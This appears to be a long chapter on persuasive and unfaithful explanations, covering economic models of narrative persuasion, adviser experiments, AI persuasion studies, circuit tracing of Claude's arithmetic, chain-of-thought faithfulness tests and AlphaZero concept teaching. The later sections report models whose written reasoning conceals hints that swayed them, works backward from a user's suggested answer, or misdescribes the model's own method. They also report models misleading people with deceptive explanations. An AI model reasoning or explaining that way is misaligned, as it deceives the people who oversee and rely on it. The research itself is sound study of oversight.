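Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate the limit with an investor called Pat, who thinks that 20 per cent of actively managed funds are good and will invest in one if he is at least 50 per cent sure it is good. His default story is that good funds have high returns in 75 per cent of years and bad funds in 25 per cent. On that story, a fund has a 35 per cent chance of a high return, and seeing one makes Pat 43 per cent sure that the fund is good. If his broker claimed that a high return proves a fund is good, Pat would reject the claim, because high returns would then occur only 20 per cent of the time and his own story would fit better. But the broker can claim that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them in about 19 per cent of years. That story fits as well as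 Pat's default and makes him 57 per cent sure (20/35), so he invests. If Pat had thought only 10 per cent of funds were good, the limit would have been 33 per cent and the broker could not have persuaded him with any story.

A reader is much easier to persuade when the data look surprising under their default story. If Pat expected returns as high as this fund's only 7 per cent of the time, the limit would be above 100 per cent, so the broker could convince him that the fund was certainly good. A long random record has the same effect, because any particular sequence of wins and losses is improbable. The ten-year record above had a probability of 1/2,772, which leaves almost no limit. More data can therefore help the adviser if they are open to interpretation, whereas data that everyone reads in the same way restrict the adviser.

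Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge that these results for unlimited stories describe an extreme case, since real readers reject some stories outright. Limiting the stories makes a large difference in their example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. If the success rate is constant, the next company has a 57 per cent chance of success. An adviser who may only claim that the success rate changed at some point can raise the forecast to 80 per cent, and one who may tell any story can raise it to 99 per cent.

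Even a biased adviser can help. A patient who can't interpret a test result may learn more from a doctor with a slight interest in selling treatment than from the bare numbers. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's warning applies mainly to readers whose own interpretation was already close to the truth.

### Rival advisers and private messages

In this theory, a rival adviser mostly makes the data useless rather than exposing a bad story. The reader adopts whichever story fits the data better, so each adviser has to improve the fit, and the best possible fit comes from a story in which the fund's record was bound to happen whether the fund was good or bad. That story gives the record a probability of 1, so by the limit above it leaves the reader's belief unchanged. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if two advisers want to push a fully open-minded reader in opposite directions, the reader ends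 up with the belief they held before seeing any data. In a trial, skilled lawyers would cancel out all the evidence that is open to interpretation, and only facts with one agreed meaning would count.

Economists' older models of competition are more optimistic because the rivals in them reveal facts, and the truth tends to come out. This difference matters for proposals to have opposing AI systems argue before a human judge. The order of speaking may matter too, since the defence may be unable to reverse the prosecutor's story if the jury has had time to absorb it.

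An honest adviser who insists on the true story is at a disadvantage, because the best defence of a correct conclusion can be an unfaithful explanation. In the entrepreneur example, the persuader can still reach 99 per cent against a rival who tells the truth, but only 76 per cent against a rival who tells a different story that leads to the same forecast as the truth and fits the past 29 times better.

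An adviser also does better by speaking to each reader privately. Suppose the broker has a second client, Oscar, who thinks 40 per cent of funds are good and expects high returns 64 per cent of the time. In the most persuasive story Oscar will accept, bad funds produce high returns in 40 per cent of years. Pat would accept that story too, but he would be only 38 per cent sure that the fund is good, so he wouldn't invest. The broker can persuade each client separately, but not both with the same story. Requiring a company to give everyone the same explanation therefore gives readers some protection.

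An adviser who wants people to ignore strong evidence may not need a rival story. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) found in a laboratory experiment that irrelevant details in a narrative pulled people's beliefs towards maximum uncertainty.

### Paid advisers in a laboratory

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with a task much like the fund example. Pairs of participants, each made up of an adviser and an investor, saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. The investor had to estimate the company's chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent the investor a story that gave the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. A third of the advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, a third if it was high and a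 third if it was low. Investors knew this but didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

Each version had 360 participants. Advisers knew the true rates in the first version, but in the second they knew only what the investors knew, so an investor who reasoned strategically would have ignored their advice. Yet the stories worked about equally well. In the second version, investors' estimates were 4.0 percentage points higher with an adviser who wanted a high estimate than with one who wanted accuracy, and 5.6 points lower with one who wanted a low estimate. In both versions, investors' estimates differed between the two kinds of biased adviser by about half as much as the advisers' claims did.

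Advisers also adjusted the parts of the story that didn't affect their pay. Those who exaggerated the current chief executive's success rate reported a lower rate for the previous chief executive than accurate advisers did, which made the story fit the record better.

In another task, investors chose between a human adviser's story and one from a computer. When the computer told the exact truth, 49 per cent of investors preferred the human's story. That figure includes stories from the one-third of advisers who were paid for accuracy, so it overstates how often investors preferred a biased story to the truth. In later rounds, Barron and Fries kept the computer's claim about the current chief executive the same and changed only the supporting details. When those details fitted the record well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story.

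Investors responded to fit much less than the theory assumes. They became about 3 percentage points more likely to accept a story when its fit rose by a tenth of the full scale, whereas the theory assumes they always take the better-fitting story. Biased advisers did respond to competition as the theory predicts, telling better-fitting stories and exaggerating less when the computer's story fitted well.

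Barron and Fries then tested three protections, with 180 participants each. They told investors what their adviser was paid for, asked investors to interpret the record themselves first, or hid the record from the adviser. Without protection, investors with a biased adviser were wrong by 15.3 points on average. The protections changed this error by −0.7, +0.5 and −0.1 points respectively, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The data don't rule out that disclosing the adviser's pay reduced the error by about two points.

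Disclosure made investors more sceptical of honest advice as well as dishonest advice. About 30 per cent of the stories from biased advisers were true. Disclosure reduced the average error by about 1.6 points when the adviser lied and raised it by about 2.4 points when the adviser told the truth, though that increase could be chance. A reader can know that an adviser has a motive to mislead without knowing which statements are misleading.

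Another pair of treatments tested whether advisers needed an explanation by showing some investors the whole story and others only the claim about the current chief executive. On average, the explanation made no difference. But the worst-fitting explanations left investors about 3 points further from the adviser's claim than no explanation did, while the best-fitting ones brought them less than 1 point closer.

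### When silence gives the explainer away

So far the reader has had all the data, but an explainer can often decide which facts to reveal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that this needn't help the explainer. Suppose each fund manager knows their fund's quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and can prove it at no cost. If investors assume that silent funds are average, with a score of 3, managers with a 4 or 5 will reveal their scores. The remaining funds average 2, so managers with a 3 reveal theirs too, and then those with a 2. Only managers with a 1 have nothing to gain by revealing their score, so investors can infer that a silent fund scored 1.

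The argument works only if investors know that the manager has the information and which way the manager wants to push them. Proof must also be easy to provide and impossible to fake, and investors must follow every step of the reasoning. In an experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), people with bad numbers often kept quiet, and many of the people they dealt with were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

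If some explainers have nothing to report, others can withhold what they know without being detected, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose a fund's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and half of managers don't know their fund's quality. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or withholding bad news, so they value a silent fund at about 0.41. Every manager who knows their fund's quality is below 0.41 then does better by saying nothing.

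Short explanations also make it hard to tell when an explainer is hiding something. An explainer with room for four of a model's 30 features has to omit 26, so a reader can't assume that any one omission is meant to conceal something. The students who judged the bail classifier had no reason to be suspicious when a summary didn't mention race. But if someone asks directly whether the model uses race, and the explainer could easily answer but doesn't, that silence suggests the explainer has something to hide.

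### A listener who can check one thing

Readers who can't check everything can still set rules for what they will accept. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2004) studied a speaker who wants a request approved and a listener who can check only one of two relevant facts. Suppose a request deserves approval if two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, add up to at least 1. A listener who always checks the first score and approves if it is at least a half decides wrongly a quarter of the time.

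If the listener lets the speaker choose which score to show and keeps the same threshold, the error rate is still a quarter. The speaker shows the higher score, so too many bad requests get through. If the listener instead announces a threshold of two-thirds, the error rate falls to a sixth. The speaker's choice is informative because a speaker who can't reach two-thirds on either score probably has a weak case. As in the fund example, the listener has to set a higher bar for evidence that the other side selected.

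### Misleading with true statements

Checking facts doesn't help when someone misleads with true statements. Todd Rogers and colleagues (2017) call this *paltering*. Suppose a company's sales have grown for ten years, but its owner expects no growth next year. When a buyer asks about next year's sales, the owner replies that sales have grown steadily for a decade.

In two pilot studies and six experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering was common in negotiations and that many people preferred it to lying. It tended to earn negotiators more than telling the truth, but it made deadlock more likely and damaged their reputation if the other side found out. People who paltered tended to excuse themselves because their words were true, while those they misled cared about the false impression. The people misled judged paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question.

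Paltering therefore makes asking directly less effective. The buyer gets a true answer instead of a silence that would raise suspicion, and has to notice that the answer was about a different year.

### Arguments written by AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion have let the AI make false claims as well as select true ones, so they test more than the choice of a story. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) showed 589 people news headlines with a language model's explanations of why each was true or false. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and misled people more than a wrong verdict alone. Explanations whose reasons didn't support the verdict were less convincing, much like the badly fitting explanations in Barron and Fries's experiment.

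Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when told how to argue. They persuaded most effectively by filling the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. Few people can check dozens of claims during a conversation, so someone talking to such a model is worse off than Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, who could decide in advance what to check.

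The evidence on private messages is mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's basic personal details, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people without such details. Without the details, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a person. This fits the prediction that tailored messages work better, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation mattered much less than training and instructions. Their sample was more than 80 times larger, so personal details probably help less than the debate experiment suggests.

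## A language model's account of how it adds two numbers

An AI system can also give a wrong account of its own reasoning when it has no side to argue. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method people learn at school, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers had traced the calculation inside the model and found that it used a different method.

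The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum. Parts that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a part that represents "the sum is near 92". The other calculation used only the last digits. Like most people, the model has memorised that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. In effect, it then picked 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method needs no carrying, because the estimate already determines the tens digit.

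The carrying explanation has perfect fidelity on every sum the model gets right, since carrying and the model's actual method both give the correct total. But a reader who believed the explanation could make wrong predictions about the model. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so the reader might expect the model to add twenty-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones. The reader would also expect an answer to be off by ten only when the last digits add up to ten or more, but a poor estimate of the total's size could cause that error in any sum.

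Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation differs from its method because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Nothing in training forced the explanation to match the method. As with the bank whose software happened to pick length of residence, the explanation could be false without anyone intending it.

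### How researchers trace a calculation

The evidence that the model doesn't carry when it adds comes from an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one word of output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes the information at each word. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be unreadable. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the neurons' output with more interpretable units called features. A feature often stands for something a person can name, such as "ends in 9". The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of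 which are active on a typical word.

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The penalty grows as more features become active. The researchers choose λ, and a higher value gives them fewer active features to read but a less accurate copy of the model.

The copy is far from exact. The researchers made one for a smaller test model with 18 layers by replacing its neurons with features. On words that the original had predicted correctly but without great confidence, the copy's first choice was the same only half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore fix the attention part at the pattern the original model used on that prompt and add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, so the match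 is not evidence that the copy takes the same steps.

With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

strength of the arrow from s to t = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s measures how active feature s is, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection from s to t. A feature's total input is the sum of the arrows that lead to it, so the researchers can work out how much of the input to the "sum ends in 5" feature comes from the "6 plus 9" feature.

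The diagram shows why the model needs that intermediate feature. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Let u be the contribution of the first digit and v that of the second. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

A feature that reads the digits directly and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. Such a feature can't represent "the sum is 5", so the model first has to recognise particular pairs of digits.

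### What the researchers cut

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program scores every node by its direct and indirect influence on the output and deletes the weakest. The table shows the result for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or deleted nodes.

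| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even the smallest of these graphs has far more parts than the four or so variables a person can relate at once. The researchers simplify the graphs further by hand, grouping features with similar roles and naming each group. Lindsey and colleagues call their published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Their diagram for 36 + 59 shows two paths, one for a rough estimate and one for the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues draw three paths for the same sum, including one for a moderately precise estimate.

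Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plot when each feature was active. The plots revealed many mistakes in the labels the researchers had based on ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled the feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". Features related to illness or crime can't be checked this thoroughly, because there is no complete list of cases to test.

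The "6 plus 9" feature also appeared in text with no visible sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as the label implied.

### Testing the graph on the real model

An attribution graph describes the copy, so researchers test it by changing features in the original model. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues set the features for "ends in 6" to the negative of their normal value. This suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the estimate of "near 92" mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the features for rough size instead, the last-digit path did not change.

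The answer 98 is weaker evidence than it looks. The model would give that answer if it replaced the missing 6 with a second 9, but someone who carried the one would also get 98 for 39 + 59. And when the researchers suppressed the 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The independence of the two paths is better evidence. A person who carries has to add the ones before the tens, so disturbing the ones should be able to affect the size of the sum, but here it hardly did.

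Lindsey and colleagues had some freedom in these tests too. They usually changed whole groups of features, and they tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. But they fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which limited how far they could fit their explanation to the results. In broader tests, the copy and the original reacted similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for a coarse claim, such as that the model has separate paths for size and last digit, than for any single arrow.

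The method cannot show some calculations. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, the graph showed that the model chose B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. That happened in the attention part of the model, which the method takes as given. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output.

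Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes, including the addition example. Related methods also leave a good deal unexplained. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, a *circuit* (a part of a network that produces a particular behaviour) typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

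The choice of tool can also change the explanation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, when they used a transcoder trained separately on each layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into its first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that collapsing steps can badly misrepresent the computation. In a toy network whose true steps the researchers knew, the transcoder matched the network's behaviour but rewrote a calculation with several steps as a sum of single steps, which the sparsity penalty favoured. In real language models, the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

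### Forty-five thousand explanations of one tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether careful tests with full access to a network's internals would leave only one correct explanation. It used networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A person could work this out as "at least one, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods always give the same answer, but through different intermediate steps.

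The researchers first looked for circuits, accepting a candidate if it still gave the right output on all the test data after they deleted everything outside it. Eighty-five circuits passed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The gate's value, computed from the gates that fed into it, always had to match the neuron's activity. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

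Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They measured the match by *interchange intervention accuracy*. A researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1", makes the corresponding change to the neurons and compares the outputs. A perfect score means the two outputs agree for every such change. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

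Testing the bail classifier on new inputs would have separated its summaries. The same test can't separate the 85 XOR circuits, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise, and every circuit handles them correctly. Changing the inside of the network is a more demanding test, but two different algorithms still passed it.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. A language model learns a vast number of tasks, so it may have fewer rival explanations than these toy networks, but nobody can search one exhaustively.

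The count of 45,543 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and presumably count a circuit with one unnecessary connection as a separate circuit. A reader may therefore learn much the same thing from many of the explanations.

One practical reply they discuss is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. This standard is reasonable, but someone has to check that an explanation meets it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of language models by changing the situation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Interpretability tools brought no improvement in its experiments,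 including those on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its written reasoning switched on.

A second reply is to demand more causal evidence. The test for circuits shows whether a circuit can do the job alone, but not whether the whole network relies on it. Stricter criteria would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to show that whatever it leaves out makes no difference. This resembles the rule for good idealisations that Sullivan applied to explanations of AI. The stricter criteria would presumably eliminate many candidates, though Méloux and colleagues don't show that only one would remain. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out either. Méloux and colleagues also mention combining many different tests, as neuroscientists do.

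*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that finding a circuit that fits the behaviour doesn't justify calling it *the* circuit. Researchers can make a weaker claim, which is enough to answer many questions. For example, to find out whether Claude carries the one, a reader needs only a feature shared by all the explanations that fit the evidence, such as that Claude works out the sum's size and last digit independently.

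### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained carrying after it had given the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does on paper. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the reasoning rather than only a description of it.

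A model doesn't always use the text it writes before an answer to work that answer out. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The attribution graph showed that it had reached this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written reasoning ended at those instead. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 64, the model wrote that the root was 8 whatever answer they suggested.

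*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) finds a similar pattern more widely. Researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed that activity towards a wrong answer, the model often changed its answer. It then sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, and sometimes gave true facts that didn't support it.

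*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) measured when the text matters by inserting errors into it. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows their results for Gemma 2, a small Google model.

| Type of question | Correct without interference | Followed the planted error |
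|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the others, because the researchers altered numbers or arithmetic signs for that row and inserted false statements for the rest. But the pattern held when they matched the errors. The model followed 6.5 per cent of false statements in school mathematics and 64.5 per cent of wrong numbers in hard arithmetic. A model specially trained in reasoning followed fewer errors overall.

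Jia and Mu's data show that the model recovers from errors planted in its reasoning on easy questions, but not that it ignores that reasoning, as they conclude. The model can still read the original question, so it may have used the reasoning, noticed the mistake and corrected it without comment. Jia and Mu used another AI to tell ignored errors from corrected ones, and the share of recoveries it classed as ignored ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on how they worded its instructions. Their evidence that the model uses its reasoning on hard questions is stronger, because a model that follows a planted error is using the text.

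This is encouraging for anyone who wants to follow superhuman reasoning, because a model is most likely to need written reasoning on the hardest problems. But difficulty depends on the model. A later model may solve in a single step a problem that an earlier one could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and the later model's written reasoning may then be a description that didn't contribute to the result.

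### Which sentence mattered

Readers also have to work out which parts of the text affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have misread the set-up, and later that it might have misplaced point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent because it led the model to find a wrong sign.

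AI judges that read the text picked out the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but much less well than the measurements would have allowed. Training a judge for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right.

A step can score zero and still be useful, because the score compares it with what the model would otherwise have written, which may have been the same step in other words. For the same reason, Du and colleagues go too far when they infer from a high chance of success at the first step that many problems are effectively solved before the response begins. A pupil who is good at long division also has a high chance of success before writing anything down, but still needs to write out the working to get the answer.

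People did even worse on a related task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, had two models solve school mathematics problems. To find which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced a later one, the researchers removed earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced a later sentence, and asked which one it was. It also showed how the later sentence would begin if the influential sentence were removed.

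Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nobody got half the questions right. A technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, their shared choice was right only 40 per cent of the time (the abstract says 42).

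One question was about a runner called James, who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The task was to pick the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began a different sentence. Most readers would instead look for the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres.

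This example suggests that the test exaggerates how much readers misunderstand. The sentence about 60 metres made no difference because the model could get the same figure from the problem. A reader who picked that sentence had found a fact the calculation needs, though it wasn't what triggered the next sentence. The models also solved all these problems easily, and the exact text seems to matter least on easy problems. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent, worse than guessing, on text from Qwen3-32B, so their difficulty depends a good deal on which model wrote the text. Nobody has run the same test on problems that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

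### Whether the text mentions a hint

A reader may care less about individual sentences than about whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

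Newer measurements are higher, partly because the experiments differ. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models with similar hints. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor believed it or that the model had chosen it before. Models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost double the earlier figure, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become more open about using hints.

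The measured rate depends on the definition. A second method, which counted any text containing a phrase such as "the professor said", put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. For the professor's opinion alone, this method gave 97.3 per cent, while the main one, which tested whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 53.9 per cent. Models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the conclusion as their own work. They were least likely to disclose a hint that they had given the same answer before (35.5 per cent) and most likely to disclose a stolen answer key (79.4 per cent).

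Hints in these tests are blunt, and real influences are often subtler. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied answers that 15 models had tailored to someone's preference. All 15 mentioned the tailoring less often in their reasoning when the preference was implied than when it was explicit. They also mentioned it less often when the preference came from a tool's output, such as a search result, than when it came from the user.

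The largest gap was between the reasoning and the answer that followed it. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, of 10,506 such cases, only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4 per cent, only the answer did in 0.5 per cent, and neither did in 11.8 per cent.

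Someone who sees only the answer will therefore usually miss the hint, even when the model has written it down in its reasoning. A customer who gets a summary of the reasoning may also miss it if the summary leaves out that sentence.

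## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People can also learn from a machine that doesn't explain its reasoning, by studying what it does. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; early version 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. This is the most direct test so far of whether people can acquire a superhuman system's knowledge.

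McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had earlier searched AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They found many, although the network had never been trained on human games. But this method can only find concepts that researchers can already name.

### How a preference between moves becomes a concept

AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then explores how the game might continue, producing one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. At each position in a line, the network's internal state includes 16,384 numbers in each of the two layers that Schut and colleagues examined.

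They defined a concept as a direction in this space, which is a list of weights v with one weight for each number. Multiplying every number by its weight and adding the results gives a position's score on the concept. The researchers looked for weights that give the preferred line at least as high a score as the rejected line at every step:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the internal state after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the state after t moves of the rejected one. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. Among all the weights that satisfy the inequalities, the method takes those with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. (A list of nothing but zeros would satisfy the inequalities as printed, so the method presumably also requires a minimum difference somewhere.)

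Suppose the internal state had only two numbers. They are (4, 5) and then (6, 6) along the preferred line, and (3, 3) and then (2, 2) along a rejected line. Both numbers are higher on the preferred line, so either could represent the concept. A second rejected line, with (5, 3) and then (7, 2), rules out the first number. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each preferred line with rejected lines that branched off at several different points. With 16,384 numbers, many directions still fit, and the method chooses among them by favoring few weights.

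To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other.

### Two filters

Some of the resulting directions represented familiar chess ideas, and others applied to only one position. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected *prototypes*, positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line again scored higher on that direction than a rejected line at every step. The student was an older version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained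 on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned the concept more slowly. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild each candidate concept from a fixed number of these directions:

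novelty = error when rebuilt from human games − error when rebuilt from AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this value was above zero for every number of directions the researchers used. The filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 in 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but not that the idea is unknown to people. The broader evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra is also fairly thin. In one layer, its games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, a difference of 5 per cent. In the other layer, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544, a difference of 3 per cent. A direction also need not correspond to a useful idea.

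### Four world champions

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved about four new puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

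| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.) The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

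The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "very complicated". In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved the bishop somewhere else, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White was better after this sacrifice, but would have been lost if the pawn hadn't moved.

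### Whether practice could explain the gain

The study had no comparison group that took both tests without studying AlphaZero's solutions, or that studied other solutions in between. The players may have improved because they learned what kind of puzzle to expect. A player who notices that the natural move is usually wrong will look for a stranger one, and will match AlphaZero more often without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that top players routinely look for unusual ideas anyway, which is plausible but untested.

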